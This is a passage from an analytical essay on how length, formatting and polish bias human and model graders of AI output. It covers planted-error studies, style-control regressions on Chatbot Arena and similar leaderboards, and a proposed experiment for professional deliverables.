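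Pairing the versions in both orders gave 5,280 comparisons. GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude-1 and 377 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk judged them, and the experts judged a sample of 200. The experts each held at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, but they weren't judging work from an occupation they had practised. Each expert judged ten pairs and spent about two minutes on each, compared with more than an hour in GDPval, where the answers were far longer.

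### What the experts preferred

Wu and Aji turned the verdicts into Elo ratings, starting every version at 1000.

| Version of the answer | Experts, 100 words | Experts, 50 words | Crowd, 100 words | Crowd, 50 words | GPT-4, 100 words | GPT-4, 50 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1162 | 1029 | 1091 | 970 | 1482 | 1096 |
| One minor factual error | 1137 | 964 | 1074 | 1002 | 1415 | 988 |
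| About three minor errors | 1024 | 873 | 1032 | 952 | 1206 | 851 |
| About three major errors | 892 | 832 | 1025 | 937 | 861 | 710 |
| Spelling mistakes | 1138 | 986 | 1041 | 941 | 1213 | 824 |
| Bad grammar | 1108 | 855 | 1015 | 921 | 771 | 582 |

Among the experts, one minor error lowered a long answer's rating by only 25 points, giving the correct version an expected score of just 54% against it. Cutting a correct answer to half its length lowered its rating by 133 points. A long answer with one minor error therefore rated 108 points above a short correct one (1137 against 1029), for an expected score of about 65%. Of the expert results, this one best fits the claim in the abstract.

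Most of the other results fit the abstract's general claim poorly. The experts rated long answers with several minor errors about the same as short correct ones, and rated long answers with major errors 137 points lower than the short correct ones. They also preferred a long answer with bad grammar (1108) to one with several minor factual errors (1024). Among the long answers with factual errors, only the one with a single minor error scored higher than the one with bad grammar, and by just 29 points. Wu and Aji (2025) kept the general claim in the abstract when they published the paper at COLING, a computational linguistics conference.

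The crowd workers did behave as the abstract describes. They rated long answers with major errors above both short correct answers and long ungrammatical ones. On average, halving the length lowered an answer's rating from the crowd by about 90 points, while three major errors lowered a long answer's rating by only 66. With the experts, the drops were about 154 points for halving the length and 270 for the major errors.

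Even the preference for long answers may not be a mistake, since the short versions had room for less advice. Wu and Aji expected this preference because the grading criteria included the level of detail. Grammar and spelling are better tests of presentation alone. In long answers, the experts took off only 24 points for spelling mistakes and 54 for bad grammar. In short answers, they took off 43 points for spelling mistakes but 174 for bad grammar, slightly more than for several minor factual errors (156).

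The design also allows a rough test of whether length hides errors, because every factual error appears in both a long and a short version. If it does, errors should lower the scores of long answers less. In the experts' grading, one minor error lowered the score by 25 points in a long answer and 65 in a short one, and several minor errors lowered it by 138 and 156. But major errors lowered it by 270 points in a long answer and 197 in a short one. The pattern isn't consistent, and the differences are small for such a small sample.

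### How far 200 verdicts can go

Twelve versions make 66 possible pairings, so the experts saw each pairing about three times. The 65% figure for the long answer with one error against the short correct one is therefore an estimate from the Elo formula, based mostly on how both versions did against the other ten, rather than a count of how often experts chose one over the other.

Each version appeared in only about 33 expert comparisons, so the standard error of a rating is roughly 60 points, or somewhat less if there are many ties, and the standard error of a gap between two ratings is around 85. The 108-point gap could easily be due to chance, but the 270-point penalty for major errors probably isn't. The study's best-supported finding about its experts is therefore that they noticed serious mistakes.

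Agreement between the experts and the other judges was also very low. Wu and Aji measured it with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. The experts scored 0.08 with the crowd, 0.09 with GPT-4 and 0.14 with Claude-1, while the two models scored 0.51 with each other. The experts' disagreement with the models, their greater number of ties and their tendency to favour whichever answer came second suggest that many of their verdicts were close to guesses. Their disagreement with the crowd needn't count against them, because the crowd barely checked facts. The study can't show how well the experts agreed with one another, because the 20 experts judged ten pairs each and no pair was judged by more than one of them.

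Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?*, tested similar weaknesses by making changes to answers, such as factual errors, fake references and richer formatting, and checking whether verdicts changed. Human and model judges were both vulnerable, to varying degrees. This supports the general concern, but these judges also compared answers to general questions, not professional deliverables.

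### Asking about accuracy separately

Wu and Aji's remedy is to collect separate verdicts on accuracy, helpfulness and language and to compute an Elo rating for each. This corrected a serious fault in GPT-4's overall verdicts, which had placed long answers with several minor errors above short correct ones, 1206 to 1096. When asked only about accuracy, GPT-4 rated the short correct answers higher, 1158 to 993. Its written reasons show that it sometimes detected major errors in a long answer and still preferred that answer to a short correct one, which suggests why the overall verdicts went wrong.

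Asking a more specific question didn't help the crowd workers, and it is of little use if graders don't check the facts. Even on accuracy, the crowd workers rated short correct answers at 963 and short answers with major errors at 955.

Wu and Aji judged the experts good, though not flawless, at identifying factual errors. Yet length seems to have influenced their accuracy ratings. The experts rated long correct answers at 1180 for accuracy, long answers with one minor error at 1090, and short correct answers at 1040. This looks like a halo effect, but the experts may also have treated missing detail as a lack of accuracy, and the sample is too small to be sure of either.

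Content also affected ratings of language. GPT-4 gave well-written answers with major factual errors a language rating of 995, compared with 1415 for correct answers and 1051 for answers with spelling mistakes. The researchers asked about each quality in a separate query, so separate queries don't guarantee independent scores.

### What professionals miss

Experiments on peer review come closer to expert grading of finished work, because the reviewers are researchers judging papers in their own field. *Keep calm and carry on* describes an experiment in which investigators added nine major and five minor errors to each of three medical papers that a journal had already accepted. Between 418 and 522 *BMJ* reviewers examined each paper, and on average they reported between 2.58 and 3.0 of the nine major errors. Nearly a quarter of reviewers found one or none, according to *Variability among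 large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance*. *The Peer Review Process* recounts a 1998 experiment by Godlee, Gale and Martyn in which no reviewer found more than five of eight planted errors.

These counts probably understate what the reviewers noticed, since someone who has found two fatal flaws has little reason to list a third. Even so, they show that experts can miss many errors in conventionally formatted papers. If graders found only a third of the errors in an attractively formatted AI report, that alone wouldn't show that the layout made them miss the rest.

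Physicians also let errors through when they edit AI drafts. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a simulation by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. The physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 13 to 15 of the 20 didn't deal with the errors adequately, according to Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025). Three quarters of the physicians considered the drafts safe. But Biro and colleagues didn't test plainer or clumsier drafts, so fluent writing is only one possible reason for the missed errors, along with haste and trust in the tool.

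Trust in AI can affect experts' judgment a great deal even when the AI's output contains no prose. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they thought came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. These radiologists were taking advice instead of grading it, and blind grading removes some of the reason to defer.

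One experiment with professionals did vary how AI presented its answers. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 US radiologists diagnose 20 cases. They randomly assigned each radiologist to work without AI or with one of three kinds of answer from GPT-4. The errors were GPT-4's own, not planted. The last column below covers cases in which GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong.

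| Format of GPT-4's answer | Average length | GPT-4's diagnosis correct | Radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 63 words | 75% | 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses, most likely first | 209 words | 65% (first on the list) | 80.0% (first on the list) |
| Step-by-step reasoning to one diagnosis | 189 words | 80% | 30.4% |

Length can't explain this result, because the list and the step-by-step answer were about equally long. A ranked list may look as if someone has already considered the alternatives, whereas a chain of reasoning gives radiologists steps to check. But the step-by-step answers did no better than the bare diagnosis in these cases. GPT-4 also made mistakes on different cases in each format, and some of those cases may have misled radiologists even without AI advice. The formats differed in content too, so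 the experiment shows more about how to organise advice than about visual polish.

No published experiment appears to have varied errors and layout independently in real deliverables graded by practitioners. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a similar gap in research on medical advice. It says fluent, confident language plausibly makes people more likely to accept AI recommendations uncritically, but it found no study that tested this directly.

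### Model judges miss different things

In experiments with model judges, which are much cheaper to run, researchers have planted errors in complete pieces of work. Alexander (2026), in *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, made seven copies of one finished project (a paper and its code) and put one fault in each. Seven models graded every copy three times against a 26-item rubric. The table gives the average percentage across all seven graders and the results for three of them.

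| Planted fault | All seven | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Sol | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 82 | 92 | 100 |
| Random numbers passed off as downloaded data | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model lacks an adjustment that the paper describes | 90 | 77 | 77 | 97 |
| Wrong headline finding | 92 | 82 | 87 | 100 |
| Tests that check nothing | 92 | 80 | 88 | 98 |
| Wrong data source named | 93 | 83 | 90 | 100 |
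| Causal claim for a model that estimates an association | 93 | 85 | 86 | 100 |
| Broken reference to a table | 95 | 84 | 93 | 100 |

Only the fabricated data lowered the mark much, and the rubric required a zero for that. Six graders applied the rule, but Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the project 100%. For the other faults, a small deduction doesn't prove that the grader missed the error. A rubric with separate items for the title, captions and cross-references may have few points to deduct for a wrong conclusion. That would still be a serious problem for anyone relying on the score, since a project with a false headline finding got 92%.

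Being strict overall didn't make a grader penalize the error heavily either. On 56 student projects, GPT-6 Sol's marks averaged 48 points below those of human teaching assistants, yet it deducted only five points for the wrong headline. The deductions for planted errors come from a single project, and the same grader's marks for identical work typically differed by almost 4 points, so the smaller deductions could be noise.

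Models do better at finding errors when that is the task. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93, and the seven they missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Litvak didn't count false alarms, so a system could have caught many errors partly by objecting to everything.

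Formatting can also change a model's verdict. *Auditing the Judge*, an ICML 2026 paper, describes HUB-J, a framework for measuring this. The researchers used cases where models and people disagreed to identify features that might be biasing the models. They then took cases where the two agreed, rewrote answers to add one of those features, and counted how often the model changed its verdict. Rewriting an answer as a comprehensive list reversed 28.6% of verdicts on average, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026). A professional tone reversed 15.4% and technical jargon 8.3%. For GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, the list format reversed 39.4%.

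Some of those reversals may come from general instability. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), swapping the order of two answers changed 14.7% of verdicts by MiniMax-M2.7, one of the more accurate judges tested. Stronger judges in the study were less swayed by harmless padding, with a measured bias of 0.547 for a small Qwen model and about 0.13 for MiniMax models. Better models reduce the problem without removing it, but none of this shows how a practising accountant or lawyer would react to the same changes.

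### The experiment that would settle it

The four-way test, with correct or wrong content in a polished or plain layout, would show whether polish makes professionals overlook errors. Researchers could start with real reports that practitioners have checked and make all four versions of each. A second person would confirm that the redesign had kept every figure and sentence. Professionals from the relevant occupation would mark the reports out of 100 and list any errors they found. Each grader would see only one version of each report and get no warning about planted errors, because a warning would make them more careful than usual.

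Suppose the reports are annual accounts like the charity's, and the wrong versions misstate total spending by 10%. These invented average marks illustrate what the experiment could find.

| | Correct total | Wrong total | Cost of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polished | 84 | 76 | 8 |
| Plain | 74 | 58 | 16 |
| Gain from polish | 10 | 18 | |

The error lowers scores by an average of 12 points across both layouts, and polish raises them by an average of 14 across correct and wrong reports. If a benchmark's published results included only these averages, readers could tell that graders like polish, but not whether it had misled them.

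Polish adds 10 points to the grade when the report is correct, which may be fair, and 18 when it is wrong. The error therefore lowers the grade half as much in a polished report as in a plain one.

There are two very different ways this could happen, which is why graders also need to list the errors they find.

| What polish does | Graders who find the error, plain / polished | Points they deduct, plain / polished | Average cost, plain / polished |
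|---|---|---|---|
| Hides the error | 80% / 40% | 20 / 20 | 16 / 8 |
| Makes graders more lenient | 80% / 80% | 20 / 10 | 16 / 8 |

Both rows produce the same marks. If polish keeps graders from noticing the error, organisers could require them to recalculate the total. If polish makes graders more lenient, recalculating would help little, because they already know the total is wrong. Organisers would instead need to ask clients how many points to deduct for such an error.

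The same data can show how large an error polish offsets. If the cost rises in proportion to the error, each 1% misstatement costs 0.8 points in a polished report. The break-even size is then

gain from polish on a correct report / cost of a 1% error in a polished report = 10 / 0.8 = 12.5%

A polished report with a 12.5% error in its total would get the same mark as a plain report with the right total. If polish didn't weaken the penalty, each 1% of error would take off 1.6 points, and the two reports would tie at an error of 6.25%. The charity's swapped digits misstate spending by only 2.1%, so the polished report would get a clearly higher mark in both cases. Real penalties are unlikely to be proportional to the size of the error, so the researchers should plant errors of several sizes and find the size at which the polished report scores lower.

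The planted errors should include omissions as well as wrong figures, given what Litvak's systems missed. Ideally they would be errors that models had made, which would answer the objection that planted errors are unusually easy or hard to spot.

GDPval-style comparisons need a separate test because graders see two reports side by side. If the totals differ, a grader knows that at least one report is wrong and may go back to the source files, whereas a client who receives only one report has no such hint. Pairing a polished, wrong report with a plain, correct one would show whether side-by-side grading helps graders catch errors that people miss in a single report.

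If marks for the same version typically varied by 15 points, the experiment would need around 110 independent gradings of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the 8-point difference. That makes 440 gradings for one size of error, less than a quarter of the 1,980 verdicts OpenAI collected on each model in GDPval.

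## Statistical control for style: from Chatbot Arena to professional work

The four-way experiment would take hundreds of new gradings. Style control, the statistical adjustment for features such as length, takes none.

Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang introduced statistical control for style in August 2024, in LMSYS's *Does style matter?*. LMSYS ran Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), a website where anyone can put a question to two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better answer. GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, ranked surprisingly high on the site, while Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than users' experience suggested. Because anyone can vote, the results describe popular taste, which experts may not share.

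### The regression

The Bradley-Terry formula predicts a vote from the difference between two models' strengths, a − b. Style control adds a term for each measured difference in style:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)))

Each z is the amount by which A's answer exceeds B's on one feature, and each γ, called a style coefficient, is the weight of that feature. The four features are length in tokens and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. The analyst estimates the strengths and coefficients together.

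To calculate z, LMSYS divided the difference by the total:

z = normalise((f_A − f_B) / (f_A + f_B))

where f is the length or the count for each answer. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by 20 out of 1,020, or 2%. Answers of 40 and 20 tokens also differ by 20, but out of 60, or 33%. Normalising then rescales the result so that one unit is one standard deviation, roughly a typical gap between two answers on the site.

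The regression can separate style from strength only because a model's answers vary in style. In an invented example, model A beats model B in 50% of the comparisons where their answers are equally long, and in 62% of those where A's answer is two units longer. Equal strengths and a length coefficient of 0.25 fit both figures. But if A's answers were always two units longer, and the two models were compared only with each other, the 62% could come from length, strength or any mixture of the two, and more votes wouldn't show which.

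| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | | | |

A one-unit advantage in length raises the chance of winning an otherwise even match from 50% to 1 / (1 + e^(−0.249)), or about 56%, which is equivalent to 43 Elo points. A one-unit advantage in lists raises it to less than 51%. The coefficients also depend on which other variables are in the regression. When length is left out, the coefficient for lists more than triples, because longer answers tend to contain more lists.

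The adjustment moved some models a long way. They are all obsolete now, so the ranks are of historical interest.

| Model | Original rank | Controlling for length | Controlling for formatting | Controlling for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

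Claude 3 Opus gained more from controlling for formatting than from controlling for length, even though length has by far the largest coefficient. How far a model moves in the ranking depends on both the coefficient and how unusual the model's style is. It also depends on how close the models' scores are, and several of these models shared sixth place.

### Length control for a model judge

The idea came from AlpacaEval, a benchmark with no human voters. A version of GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) fitted a regression with terms for the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. They then set the length term to zero and recalculated the win rate. The length term levels off as the difference in length grows, so very large differences count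 for little more than large ones.

To test it, they told models to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. A good scoring method should give a model similar scores either way.

| Model | Raw win rate, told to be concise | Raw win rate, told to give detail | Length-controlled, told to be concise | Length-controlled, told to give detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 22.9% | 64.3% | 41.9% | 51.6% |
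| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 24.6% | 23.0% | 23.2% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 24.4% | 18.2% | 30.3% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 9.4% | 23.2% | 21.6% | 33.8% |

The swing fell from 41 points to 10 for GPT-4 Turbo, but only from 14 to 12 for the older GPT-4, although that is a smaller change relative to its higher score. Some of the remaining swing may be deserved, because a brief answer can leave out something useful.

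Length control also raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. Arena had no style control then, so its ranking still rewarded length. The result suggests that GPT-4 gave length more weight than the public did, but it can't show that the public gave length the right weight. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that Arena's voters may attend to surface features.

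They also noticed that a developer could cheat by cutting an answer short whenever the model was doing badly. The regression would then attribute the losses to length and raise the model's score. They therefore slightly penalised large length coefficients, so that the regression attributes poor results to the model first.

### Tone and waiting time

In 2025 Arena extended style control to emoji and tone, using a Gemini model to sort answers into five levels from very negative to very positive. With these controls, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell, and the more neutral Claude 3.7 rose. Before any adjustment, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked for an insult ("Roast me"). Controlling for tone would take away credit for the rudeness those users requested.

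Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard built into a chat application, where users occasionally see two answers and pick one. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. The leaderboard's regression controls for length, the amount of formatting and loading time. Controlling for length alone dropped Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth. Controlling for formatting alone raised OpenAI's o3 from ninth to fifth, because o3 often returned plain text. With all three controls, o3 was ninth again.

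Users preferred answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests they associate a wait with careful thought. They may sometimes be right, since models that reason before answering are slower and did better on Showdown's harder prompts. Controlling for loading time dropped the reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.1 from second to seventh. If the extra reasoning had improved its answers, part of that drop came from removing credit for better answers.

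### Arena's practice and its expert prompts

Style control has been the default view of Arena's leaderboard since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026). One exception is the leaderboard for web-search chatbots, which went back to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model by default in August 2025 because style had different effects there, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. In May 2026 Arena added two controls for comparisons that start in the middle of an ordinary chat. One corrects for voters favouring the answer on the left, and the other for an advantage to models from the same company as the earlier replies. Correcting for screen position is much easier to defend than correcting for length, because being on the left can't make an answer better.

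In November 2025 Arena also launched an expert leaderboard and eight occupational ones, including law and government, medicine, and business and finance. The expert leaderboard uses the 5.5% of prompts that show the most specificity and depth of reasoning. The "expert" label therefore describes the prompts and doesn't establish the voters' occupations.

Rankings on expert prompts differ from those on general prompts even after style control. In LMArena's *Studying the Frontier*, which uses data from December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 were almost level on general prompts, at 1460 and 1465, but scored 1545 and 1440 on expert prompts. Differences in length or formatting can't easily explain that 105-point gap, which gives Claude an expected score of about 65% against Grok.

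Scale has better information about who is voting, because it takes users' job titles from their résumés. Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, analysed about 108,000 comparisons and found that profession affected which models people preferred, even after controlling for style and topic. On coding tasks, software engineers liked the Claude 4.5 models more than other users did. The paper doesn't report separate style coefficients for each profession, so we can't tell whether the engineers cared less about formatting. Still, it is risky to use coefficients estimated from the public's votes to predict how professionals grade.

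### When researchers and physicians vote

The most informative comparison comes from *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which collected over 20,000 votes from researchers who asked questions about the scientific literature and voted on answers with citations. The 102 researchers in the initial phase had each written at least two peer-reviewed publications and received an hour of training. The table compares SciArena's coefficients with those from Search Arena, where the public votes on chatbots that search the web.

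| Feature | SciArena, researchers | Search Arena, public |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.141 | 0.33 |
| Number of citations | 0.039 | 0.209 |
| Citations that support the claim | 0.155 | 0.29 |
| Citations that are irrelevant (for SciArena, also contradictory) | −0.154 | 0.27 |

The public rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as good ones, while the researchers penalised the irrelevant ones. This is good evidence that the researchers judged more than whether a response looked scholarly. The study's method also shows how to improve style control. A count of citations mixes style with substance, and Zhao and colleagues separated the two by having a model check whether each citation supported the text.

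SciArena's lower length coefficient is weaker evidence, because the size of a unit depends on how much the answers on a site vary in length. A one-unit advantage in length gave an answer about a 53.5% chance of winning an otherwise even match. SciArena also asked the models for plain text and had another model standardise the format. This removed most of the formatting that might have swayed voters, so the study can't show how researchers respond to headers or bold text.

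Clinicians gave similar results on *MedArena* (2026). The length coefficient was 0.118, with a 95% interval from −0.073 to 0.322. In an otherwise even match, an answer with a one-unit advantage in length could therefore have anywhere from a 48% to a 58% chance of being chosen. Clinicians were more likely to choose answers with bold text and slightly less likely to choose answers with lists. Style control changed the ranking of the top models only slightly, which *MedArena* interprets as evidence that the ranking mainly reflects perceived clinical usefulness. But this shows only that the measured features don't explain the ranking, and an unmeasured one, such as a confident tone, could still influence it.

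A third group of professionals did seem to respond to length. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 US physicians compared answers from GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenEvidence, a specialised clinical tool. They graded blind, in their own specialties. OpenEvidence came first on all five criteria and GPT-5.5 came last. GPT-5.5's answer was the shorter one in 83.4% of its head-to-head comparisons.

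The researchers then separated the comparisons by whether a system's answer was longer or shorter. When its answer was longer, each of the four systems, including GPT-5.5, won more often than it lost on both accuracy and completeness. The accuracy result is more surprising, since a longer answer contains more statements that could be wrong. Physicians may have treated a missing caveat as an inaccuracy, or length may have created a halo effect. The physicians submitted all five ratings after a median of 127 seconds, which leaves little time for checking sources. Ratings of source quality depended least on length.

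Splitting the data this way is cruder than a regression because it doesn't account for how much longer an answer was or what formatting it had. Feng and colleagues have published the questions, answers and ratings, so anyone could add style control. This would be worth doing partly because OpenEvidence supplied the questions and sent out the surveys, and about half the graders had OpenEvidence accounts.

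### What a reanalysis of GDPval would need

Nobody appears to have published a style-controlled reanalysis of GDPval. SciArena and MedArena come closest, but their voters judged answers on a screen, not slide decks or workbooks.

The 220 public tasks and the published win rates aren't enough for such an analysis. An analyst would need every verdict with both deliverables, the names of the competitors, and codes for the task and the grader. The grader codes matter because one grader who strongly dislikes dense slides may account for many verdicts. Patwardhan and colleagues also asked some graders to rank more than two deliverables at once, so the analyst would need to know which verdicts came from the same ranking.

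Organisers have a reason to withhold this information, since developers could train models on it to please the graders. Scale AI doesn't share the votes behind its rankings with outsiders. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* describes a compromise in which the ranking code is open and a fraction of the data is public.

Headers and bold text are poor measures of how a financial report looks. For finished files, an analyst could turn each page into an image and measure features like these:

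| Feature | Possible measure | How it can also be substance |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Words, pages or slides | Extra pages may cover extra cases |
| Charts | Number, or share of the page | The client may have asked for them |
| Rendering faults | Text cut off, elements overlapping, missing characters | A cut-off table hides figures |
| Colour | Number of colours, contrast between text and background | Colours may separate inputs from formulas |
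| White space | Share of the page left empty | A half-empty page may lack required content |

One coefficient per feature probably won't fit every kind of file. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) found this problem on Compar:IA, the French government's public counterpart to Arena. Code blocks were associated with 13.1% higher odds of winning on coding requests and 6.1% lower odds on writing requests, but seemed to make no difference when averaged over all requests. White space could similarly help a slide but make a spreadsheet harder to use.

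GDPval had each model do every task three times and compared each attempt with the same human deliverable, which gives it an advantage over a public leaderboard. An analyst could check whether the best-looking of GPT-5's three attempts at a task won most often, with the task, model and opponent held constant. The attempts might still differ in accuracy, but much less than work by different models on different tasks.

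### An invented win rate, adjusted

Suppose a model beats human professionals in 62% of comparisons, leaving out ties. Its deliverables have an average style advantage of 1.2 units, and the style coefficient is 0.25. A 62% win rate corresponds to a lead of

ln(0.62 / 0.38) = 0.49

on the Bradley-Terry scale. Style accounts for 1.2 × 0.25 = 0.30 of it, leaving 0.19. Converting back gives

1 / (1 + e^(−0.19)) = 0.547

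or about 55%. The model is still ahead, but more than half of its lead on this scale came from style. (The calculation uses the average style advantage. A full analysis would adjust each comparison separately and give a slightly different figure.)

Removing the whole style advantage assumes that the client doesn't value style at all. If half of the graders' preference for style matched what the client wanted, the right deduction would be 0.15, and the adjusted win rate would be 58%. Readers can't tell from the verdicts which deduction is right, so an organiser who publishes only the 55% has chosen the full deduction for them.

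The coefficient is also uncertain. If its interval were as wide as the one for length on *MedArena*, it would run from about 0.05 to 0.45. The adjusted win rate could then be anywhere from 61% to 49%, so it would be unclear whether the model or the humans did better. Such estimates can be unstable even within one study. The votes in *RSI Arena* came in two stages, and the length coefficient was 0.169 in one, with an interval that included zero, and 0.394 in the other.

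A rough formula shows how many verdicts an analyst would need. With evenly matched competitors and a single style feature measured in standard deviations,

standard error of the coefficient ≈ 2 / √n

where n is the number of independent verdicts. GDPval's 1,980 verdicts on one model would give a 95% interval of about ±0.09. But three graders judged each deliverable, and if their three verdicts carry no more information than one, n falls to 660 and the interval widens to ±0.15. Overlap between features widens it again. If the other features predict three quarters of the variation in page count, the interval for page count doubles to about ±0.3, which is wider than the coefficient in the example.

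Pooling all seven models in GDPval would reduce that uncertainty to about ±0.12, provided graders respond to page count the same way for every model. A benchmark of that size could therefore estimate the effect of one or two broad features fairly well, but it couldn't separate the effects of a dozen features that usually occur together.

### Does the adjusted ranking measure quality better?

Compar:IA provides the best test so far, with about 137,000 French votes on 116 models. When the regression included only formatting, each extra standard deviation of bold text was associated with 19.0% higher odds of winning. After Zilinskas and colleagues added length, vocabulary and sentence structure, the figure was 11.0% on a slightly smaller set of votes, equivalent to raising a 50% chance of winning to about 52.6%. An extra standard deviation of length was associated with 44.6% higher odds among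 shorter answers, compared with 6.3% among longer ones.

If style control removes only bias, the adjusted ranking should agree better with tests that have right answers and give no marks for looks. Zilinskas and colleagues checked seven such benchmarks. These are the three with the most interpretable results and the one exception to the pattern:

| Benchmark | Models compared | Rank correlation, raw | Formatting controlled | All features controlled |
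|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond, science questions | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| FrontierMath, mathematics | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
| Aider Polyglot, coding | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

Controlling for formatting lowered the correlation on all seven benchmarks, though each drop could be due to chance. Controlling for everything lowered it on six. More capable models may also be better at laying out an answer, and if so, the control removes some of the evidence of their ability. The benchmarks are an imperfect standard, since a model can be excellent at physics and still give poor advice on a tenancy agreement. But these results don't support treating the adjusted ranking as the true one, and Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings.

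Length is the clearest example of a style feature that can reflect content. Suppose one model writes six-page memos that cover three legal risks, and another writes four-page memos that cover two. Graders prefer the longer memos because of the third risk. The regression includes the page count but not the number of risks, so it attributes the wins to length, and the two models' adjusted ratings come out equal. Those ratings estimate how the models would compare if their memos were the same length, but the client has to choose between the memos they actually write.

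The choice of features also affects the rankings more than it should. Adding length and language to the Compar:IA regression reordered the models considerably, although it raised the share of votes predicted correctly only from 63.5% to 64.2%. With all the features included, 36 of the 116 models moved at least ten places from their original rank, and the open model gpt-oss-120b fell 48. Two regressions that fit the votes almost equally well can therefore produce quite different leaderboards. The site's live leaderboard has its own version of style control, and in July 2026 turning it on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to first.

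The effect of any style feature the analyst leaves out stays in the model's estimated strength. Arena's original four features did not include tone, for example, so cheerful models kept their advantage until someone measured tone. With slide decks, a generally professional look would probably also go unmeasured.

A style coefficient also doesn't show whether the preference behind it is a mistake. On Compar:IA, more varied vocabulary was associated with 16.8% higher odds of winning, a larger increase than for bold text. Voters might like varied vocabulary merely as a matter of style, or the variety might come from precise technical terms, which make an answer more useful. In conversations where the user had sent more than one message, the association with bold text shrank by about three quarters, while the one with vocabulary hardly changed. That fits the idea that engaged readers rely less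 on visual cues, but users who choose to continue a conversation may also differ in other ways from those who stop after one message.

An analyst could get closer to the question of misjudgement by adding facts about substance to the regression, as SciArena did with citations. For professional deliverables, auditors would count the errors in each file, and the analyst would model its appeal as

appeal = model's strength + γ × polish − δ × errors + η × polish × errors

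Graders then deduct δ − η × polish for each error. If η is above zero, they deduct less for an error in a polished file than in a plain one, which is the pattern the four-way experiment is designed to detect. This version would use mistakes that models actually make, and would need an audit but no new grading. It would still be weaker evidence than an experiment, because models that produce polished files may also make subtler errors, and η would then be positive even if polish had no effect on the graders. To reduce that risk, the auditors would have to record how serious and how visible each error was, without seeing the original layout.

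## Scoring correctness and presentation separately: AA-Briefcase and TREC RAG 2026

Style control is meant to remove the effect of presentation from verdicts that graders have already given. A benchmark can instead score presentation separately from the start, as Wu and Aji did with short answers and Schwarcz and colleagues did with legal work. AA-Briefcase, which the testing company Artificial Analysis released in June 2026, does this for spreadsheets, slide decks and other office files.

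### How AA-Briefcase splits the grade

Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) describes four simulated projects, each lasting several weeks, in data science, product management, banking operations and heavy-industry strategy. The projects contain 91 tasks, such as building a financial model or preparing a board presentation. The nearly 2,000 source files include thousands of emails and chat messages, some of which contradict each other. Experts from companies including Google and McKinsey developed the tasks.

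Each deliverable gets three kinds of grade:

| Part | What the judge decides | Form of the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Checks | Whether the model followed instructions, found requirements hidden in the files, used the right evidence and reached the right conclusions | Pass or fail on each check |
| Analysis | Which of two models' deliverables is "more thorough, analytically rigorous, and well-supported" | Preference or tie |
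| Presentation | Which of the two is "more professionally presented" | Preference or tie |

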